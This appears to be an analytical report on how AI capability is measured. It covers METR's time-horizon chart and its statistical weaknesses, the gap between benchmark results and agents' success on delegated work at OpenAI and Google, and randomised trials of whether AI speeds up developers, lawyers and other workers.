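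In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for faster recent progress. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6's result made the prediction look much too low. Cotra notes that of the 19 software engineering tasks METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

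In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so a 40-hour horizon would have been an extrapolation beyond the tasks METR had given to an AI.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some judgment-heavy tasks on which models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly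 every 3.6 months. At 40 hours, a working week is about twice the horizon that the long-run trend implied for the end of 2026.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about ten. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two doubling times that METR calculated in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. Some news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months matches the pace since 2023.

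Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have trained models for these fields, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, had not accelerated in the same way, though Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

### Long tasks that nobody has timed

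The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In the January 2026 suite, METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of tasks in the whole suite and used an expert's estimate instead. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

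The March 2026 note from METR estimated how large the errors might be. It compared the times of contractors who had done the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with contractors' later times. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates will take eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty.

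Such errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. Similarly, the top scorers in an exam are more likely than others to have been lucky. An AI that passes these tasks is credited with completing longer tasks than it did. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and for the best models METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

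Failed human attempts bias the result in the opposite direction. METR's average leaves out a contractor who gave up after ten hours, even though that attempt suggests the task takes longer than the successful times imply. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's central estimate is that correcting for random error in task lengths lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%. If the two corrections can simply be multiplied, they almost cancel out. They come from separate analyses, though, so the errors can't be assumed to cancel.

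### How passing more tasks can lower the horizon

METR's formula can give a model a lower time horizon when its results improve. In the March 2026 note, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes lowered its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine.

This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallow curve still predicts a fair chance of success on very long tasks, and the suite had no tasks above 30 hours to test that prediction. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises instead, and in this test it almost doubled to over two hours.

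METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, some of which allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every AI. METR had also mistakenly included an extra term in its fitting procedure, which made the curves too shallow. When it removed the term in March, some recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

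A handful of tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so models might have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 was also good at this type of optimisation problem generally, so METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

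METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and it often changes an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals account for this uncertainty, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. For example, a seven-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would fall within its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Between two minutes and half an hour

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all 26 AIs. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that could do two-minute tasks therefore needed little further improvement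 to do many half-hour tasks.

Their method predicted results on left-out tasks better than METR's formula did, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are mostly models from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same curve.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI has steps that always represent the same gain in capability, in the way that a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. On this view, a straight line on METR's chart shows that task length has grown exponentially, but not necessarily that capability has.

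The flat stretch clearly illustrates what Lewis describes, but another of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports METR. Their method produces a separate score for each AI's ability, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good index of ability at software tasks, even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

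The new, longer tasks could also have flat stretches. If 100-hour tasks turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than 20-hour tasks, a small improvement in AI could multiply the horizon by five. Nguyen and Fithian note that a plot of difficulty against human time would show this, but checks on METR's formula would not.

### Which conclusions survive

These criticisms do not overturn the exponential trend, because an error in a single horizon has little effect on a growth rate measured over several years. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.6 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were six hours, the doubling time would be 5.2 months. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

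It also seems right that progress has been faster than one doubling every seven months. In the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 3.3 months, or every 4.6 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is halved. The flat stretch can't explain this pace, because both models' horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

Comparisons between neighbouring models are much less reliable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and their published horizons imply a doubling time of about two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were half the published figure, the doubling time would be 15 months. An apparent acceleration or slowdown based on one new model is therefore mostly noise.

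The horizon lengths are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as contractors typically differ. Opus 4.6's 12 hours could then be about 5 hours or about 28. This matters a great deal to a company that wants to assign the model an eight-hour task today, but less to someone forecasting when AI will reach a given horizon, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace.

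METR's chart would understate the rate of progress if its strongest contractors tended to do the hardest tasks, because they would finish those tasks faster than an ordinary professional. Suppose they are twice as fast, so that a 16-hour task is recorded as eight hours. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to eight over 21 months, it would appear to have doubled three times, or once every seven months. The true horizon would have risen from one hour to 16, doubling four times, or once every five and a quarter months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

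## Whether success on long test tasks carries over to ordinary work

Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do METR test tasks that take a person about a working week. But when OpenAI's researchers gave agents two- to four-hour tasks in October 2026, the agents finished fewer than half without help. Both results can be right, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard for AI, and the two organizations count hours and successes differently.

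### What a test task leaves out

Suppose a shop's software files some receipts under the wrong date. A test task based on this fault would include a description of it, the relevant files and a rule for success, such as filing 50 sample receipts under the right dates. In the shop, the work might begin when the owner remarks that the March figures look odd. A developer first has to find out whether the software is at fault or a shop assistant typed something wrong. The developer may know that a colleague is rewriting the same file this week. They may also remember that the tax software relies on the old date format, so a repair that corrects every date would still fail if it caused errors in the tax return.

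Writing the code may take as long in a test as in ordinary work. But the test leaves out finding the problem, which someone else has already done, and it ends before anyone has to use the solution.

METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. They have complete instructions and automatic scoring, and they leave out the earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge, familiarity with the code, and dealings with other people that real work often involves.

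Shared history also affects how long people take, and METR's contractors start without it. If an employee needs two hours for a task that takes a contractor eight, an AI with an eight-hour horizon would struggle with it, even if METR measured that horizon accurately.

Ordinary work is easier for AI than test tasks in some ways. A researcher can choose which tasks to hand over, add a missing detail halfway through, and use a half-finished result. Only measurement can show how much harder ordinary work is overall.

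### When people judge the result

In its original time-horizon paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which are more like real work. In follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. In another METR study, software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard automated test.

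A scoring program checks only what its author thought to test. A maintainer has to keep the software working for years, and may reject correct code because it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. A rejected change can still be useful if it needs only ten minutes of tidying. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so the rejection rate for AI changes should be compared with the rate for human ones.

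Halving an AI's success rate can shorten its time horizon by much more than half. An AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours might pass 82% of one-hour tasks and 99% of one-minute tasks. If maintainers reject half of its passing work at every length, it does acceptable work on 41% of the one-hour tasks and just under 50% of the one-minute tasks. Its success rate then stays below 50% however short the task, so it no longer has a 50% horizon. Real rejection rates probably vary with task length, but a modest change in the standard for success can still produce a very large ratio between two horizons.

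### Work that needs judgment

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If training mainly improves work that a program can check, tests scored by programs will overstate progress on other work.

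In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press reports of the evaluation-design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. A summary of Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. But Newsroom America and Faisal also both quote METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

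The summary is wrong if "the bar" means the one METR set for this task. The other statements are compatible if that bar is somewhat lower than the standard METR's staff would require to adopt an evaluation. The phrases about the bar are METR's own, while "useful" and "good enough" are the reporters' paraphrases, so it is safer to rely on METR's words. On that reading, the best models went from clearly failing to borderline acceptable in about a year, but had not yet produced a design that METR wanted to use.

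Faisal notes that having so few judgment tasks makes future progress on this kind of work hard to forecast. The small number also makes a score of zero less conclusive. If METR's staff had scored ten designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). A human baseline would help too, because METR's staff might also reject most of the evaluations their own colleagues propose. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

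### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can avoid artificial tasks by recording what happens when their own staff delegate work to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates OpenAI published on 18 November for delegated research tasks. The headline rate, 46%, is the share of tasks that an agent finished without anyone stepping in.

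| Time a person would need | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI had explained its method for an earlier set of rates. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Nobody timed a person doing the work. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and points on the trend line with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It called its measurement efforts preliminary, and it may have refined the method by November.

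The success rate depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count. In the September data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the same was true in October, and the 35% counts only unaided work, agents would have succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks, counting those where a person helped. The same post announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the November rates only because the claim is limited to well-defined tasks done under human direction.

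Google published comparable data on internal use in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model and its test results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted both companies' data into time horizons. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### Better agents or better delegation

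The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so the higher success rates could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Sorting tasks by length does not solve this, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour programming job can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work. If checks make up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 30%. If checks grow to 40% of the tasks, it rises to about 47% even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring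 runs between January and August, though their use for code grew too.

Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. A researcher who finds that an agent handles routine repairs may start to give it harder ones, so its success rate can fall even as it gets better. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell whether the harder work or the agent's improvement has the larger effect on the success rate.

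Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter just as much. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, and 46% of those succeed. That is about 28 known successes, so the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The omission probably raises the published rate if researchers tend to abandon failed attempts without comment, and lowers it if they tend to accept good results without comment.

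The classifier may also make mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's freelance work as human evaluators did. Work is easier for OpenAI's classifier to judge when a later event, such as a test result, shows whether it succeeded, but a researcher may discover only weeks afterwards that an experiment had a bug.

### How large the gap is

Naam, an author and investor, argues that these data contradict influential forecasts of AI progress. The comparison uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict the time horizon that METR would measure, including for models METR has not tested. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon of 16 minutes and 41 times Google's of 9 minutes. The predictions would therefore be about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

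The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast from the AI Futures Project, does even worse, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Faisal says the gap has roughly tripled since June.

Anyone can roughly check the 16 minutes from the two October success rates, using the kind of curve that METR fits to its own data. On a doubling scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours. The odds of success are 0.46/0.54 at the shorter length and 0.35/0.65 at the longer, so the logarithm of the odds falls by 0.46 when the length doubles. Extending this trend in both directions gives the October horizons below, and the same calculation with the March rates gives the others.

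| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% matches Naam's adjusted figure. The table also shows this horizon growing slowly, as observed, by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, with a doubling time of about five months, not far from the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. Whether the field data contradict rapid exponential growth therefore depends on which success rate is used.

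The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because this calculation extends the line far below two hours, the shortest task length in the published rates used here. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. Success rates for tasks shorter than two hours would give a more reliable estimate of the 80% horizon.

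An 80% success rate may still be the more useful standard for anyone deciding what to delegate, because failed attempts take time to find and redo. Naam is right to ask about it. But the ratio of 33 at that standard is an unreliable measure of how much tests and ordinary work differ. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's field data. This assumes that METR's figure is a 50% horizon and that OpenAI's researchers were using agents of about that strength in October.

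### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that researchers may have given the agents impossible tasks.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on an index need not represent equal gains in capability, so converting an index score into hours is risky. But METR's direct measurement gives a similar answer. In METR's data, 80% horizons have typically been between a tenth and a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, which is 15 to 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The choice of index might account for half of the gap, but not for most of it.

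Anthropic's possible lead matters more for another pair of ratios in Naam's post. The best model available on 1 September had a predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. If that model came from Anthropic, these ratios compare one company's model with two other companies' internal results. The ratios of 33 and 41 don't have this problem, because they compare each company's internal results with predictions for its own models. Anthropic's agents may do better at Anthropic, but Naam complains that the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

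Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher might ask an agent to make a new training method work when the method is a bad idea. The agent could run the right experiments and correctly report that the method fails, and a classifier might still mark the agent as having failed. METR's tasks are much less likely to be impossible, since people have completed most of them.

Even a small share of such tasks has a large effect at 80% success. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed on more than 80% of them overall, however short the tasks are. The next table repeats the calculation for October with different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the share is the same at every task length. The last column compares each result with the nine hours predicted for OpenAI's models.

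| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the remaining tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 15% | 34 minutes | 16 times |
| 30% | 1 hour 18 minutes | 7 times |
| 50% | 4 hours 29 minutes | 2 times |

Good tasks that the classifier wrongly marks as failures would have the same effect as impossible ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. A share of 15% seems plausible for research, but 50% would be surprising, because researchers would soon stop delegating so many hopeless tasks.

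ErnestScribbler's statistical study of METR's data, published eight days after Naam's post, gives a factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in the human times, which could reduce the gap from 33 times to about 14. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical study of METR's data found a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, and both of Naam's field horizons fall within it. If delegated tasks follow the same pattern, a slightly better agent could raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 30, which would reduce the gap to about 18 times.

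Differences in context also matter. OpenAI's estimates of human time may describe researchers who know the project well, unlike METR's contractors. If a researcher steps in to give the agent a detail they forgot to include, the task no longer counts as finished without help, even though METR would have put that detail in the instructions.

The effects of these mismatches multiply. If a researcher who knows the project needs a third of a contractor's time, nine contractor hours are three researcher hours. If 30% of delegated tasks are also impossible, the gap shrinks from 33 times to little more than two. Both assumptions are invented, and opposite biases could widen the gap again. For example, researchers probably delegate the tasks that suit agents best, which makes the field results look better than they would for all research work.

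The objections therefore seriously weaken the figure of 33, but they weaken Naam's practical point much less. A research manager who read METR's chart and gave agents nine-hour tasks, expecting them to finish four out of five, would be badly disappointed. METR similarly warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's daily work. Calling the chart "wrong" is too harsh a criticism of METR's measurements, but it is fair when people use them to forecast what agents will do in an office.

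### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use a random sample of tasks that researchers had delegated, with the files saved as they were when the work began. An outside group such as METR could run the agents from March and October on the same 200 tasks. Any difference in their success rates would then come from the agents, not from which tasks researchers chose to delegate. With 200 tasks, a success rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a doubling from 23%.

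People who know the projects would need to do some of the same tasks while being timed. Their times would replace the estimates, and their failures would show roughly how many tasks are impossible. If contractors new to the project did some of these tasks too, the group could convert METR's contractor hours into employee hours. Reviewers would judge all the results by the standard they apply to a colleague's work, without knowing who or what produced them. They would also need to review agents' work on METR's own tasks, because otherwise a stricter standard of review would make agents look worse at ordinary work than at METR's tasks.

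The agents should be able to ask questions, as an employee would, and the group should report separate success rates for work done with and without answers. It would also have to publish results for short tasks, since the 80% horizon seems to fall in that range.

Even this design would cover only the work researchers already delegate. As of August 2026, high-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. To learn how well agents plan, a company would have to give them randomly chosen planning tasks, including some its researchers would rather do themselves.

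## Trials of whether AI makes skilled workers faster

OpenAI's data show how often agents finish the tasks its researchers delegate, but not whether the researchers get more done as a result. Measuring that requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. A test score can't provide that estimate because it measures the AI working alone.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial randomly assigns who may use AI, or on which tasks, because the same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without it. If 200 accountants toss coins to decide who closes the month's books with AI, the two groups will differ in skill, and in the state of their clients' records, only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how big a gap chance alone is likely to produce. Choi and Xie's accounting study lacked this safeguard because firms chose for themselves whether to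 use AI.

Randomising tasks rather than people usually takes far fewer participants, because researchers can compare each person's work with and without AI. But it suits only work that divides into separate tasks, and it can't show what happens when people reorganise their whole week around AI.

Researchers must also decide what the comparison group may use. If that group can't use any AI, the trial measures AI's total effect, but if it can use an older tool, the trial measures only the new tool's advantage over the old one. People who have access to AI may also choose not to use it. If access saves 6% of working time on average but only half the people use the tool, the saving among users is 12%, provided that access makes no difference to the others.

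A trial's result depends just as much on which outcome it measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes, but a typical study used only five. An assistant could help programmers finish tasks sooner while making the code longer and leaving the customer no better off, so trials that measure different outcomes can disagree and still both be right.

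### METR's 2025 trial

In the best-known trial, which randomised tasks, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on large projects the developers already knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had contributed to it for five years.

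Each developer listed real work, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For almost all tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which run AI in the background.

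The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They reported how long each one took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

They estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers adjusted for difficulty because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

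Few people had expected the slowdown. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. Even after finishing the study, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

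Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help little, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The other three explanations are that the AI was unreliable, struggled with large and complex projects, and lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors share.

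Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This evidence is limited, though, because there were only 16 developers, so each group was very small.

Another objection is that the developers may have done more work per task with AI. They did write 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. However, those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the rest, when they should have slowed down more if extra work were the cause.

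The objection to the sample is stronger, because developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join, and few programmers have spent five years on one mature project. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. The finding that developers wrongly believed they had worked faster is more likely to hold, because it doesn't depend on how good the tools were.

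### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

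METR considers its own estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

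A small invented example shows how much damage this can do. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, six of them take five hours because it gets in the way, and the other four take only one hour. AI therefore cuts the total from 40 hours to 34, a saving of 15%. The trial's estimate depends on which tasks the developer submits:

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Estimated effect of AI |
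|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 34 | 15% less time |
| The six slower ones and two of the faster ones | 32 | 32 | None |
| Only the six slower ones | 24 | 30 | 25% more time |

The coin toss works properly in all three cases, and each estimate is right for the tasks submitted. But randomization can balance only the tasks that the developer submits. People who refuse to take part add to the error. Suppose a colleague has another 40 hours of work, would finish it in 20 with AI, and won't join the trial. With AI, the two developers would save 26 of their 80 hours, or about a third, but a trial of the first developer's eight tasks would find no effect.

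Some developers also abandoned tasks after random assignment, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. If people give up on the hardest no-AI tasks, the no-AI average comes from the easier ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. Agents also made the time records unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. AI looks slower if they log that time under both tasks, and faster if they log only the minutes spent writing instructions.

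METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025. Newer models probably do speed developers up, since most of the known biases make the measured speedup too small. But the intervals around both of the trial's estimates include zero, so the conclusion also relies on what developers told METR, and the trial gives little idea of how large the speedup is.

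Researchers could avoid some of these problems by paying more, running shorter trials or setting the tasks themselves. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered such a design in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT firm to no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one for one day of programming in August 2026. Everyone had the same 14 tasks, so nobody could hold back the ones that suited AI. The tasks were based on private code that no AI could have seen in training. People learned their condition only when they logged in, so they couldn't stay at home because they had been assigned no AI.

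Even this trial has no true comparison group for staff who can't code. The researchers thought it unfair to ask these staff to program without AI, so they put them only in the AI groups and will count their performance without AI as zero. They also removed any task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, which probably makes AI look less helpful than in ordinary work. The registry lists no results yet.

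### Earlier trials and those of 2026

Early trials of coding assistants found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data.

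*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials of a similar assistant in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points. The 95% interval, roughly 6% to 46%, is about as wide as the one from METR's trial of 16 developers, though METR measured a different outcome. Output varies so much between developers that a trial that randomises people needs thousands of them. METR's 16 developers are still far less representative. MIT Sloan reports gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior developers and 8% to 13% for senior ones, which makes it less surprising that METR's experienced developers gained nothing.

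*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites an average productivity gain of 14% to 15% for customer support agents using AI, and 34% for novices. These figures come from a gradual rollout rather than random assignment.

Trials published in 2026 have more mixed results because they also measure the quality of the work. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, customer service staff with AI responded faster and got higher customer ratings. But customers came back for further help just as often, so the staff had probably not solved more of their problems. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), an experiment with 128 staff of an industrial company, AI made staff faster at finding, packaging and creating knowledge. It improved the quality of what they packaged and created, but lowered the quality of what they found.

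An unusually long trial gave patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI drafting tool for three months. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the tool raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would lift an average lawyer above about 65% of those without AI. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and the result would be misleading if different kinds of people dropped out of the groups with and without AI.

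The researchers also tested what the lawyers had learned. Senior lawyers who had used AI for 90 days showed better judgment than those who hadn't, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and more of them scored either very well or badly. David Autor, the economist who led the study with Google researchers, warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in an interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). A firm that judged its juniors by their AI-assisted drafts could easily overestimate what they had learned.

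### From saved time to finished products

People change what they do when some tasks start to take less time, so time saved is not the same as value gained. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. When AI halves the time a pull request takes, the engineer still writes four documents a day but now writes eight pull requests.

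With AI, the old day's work takes six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If pull requests once took five hours and now take one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. An example might be an attractive dashboard that would have taken a week to build by hand but that nobody much needed.

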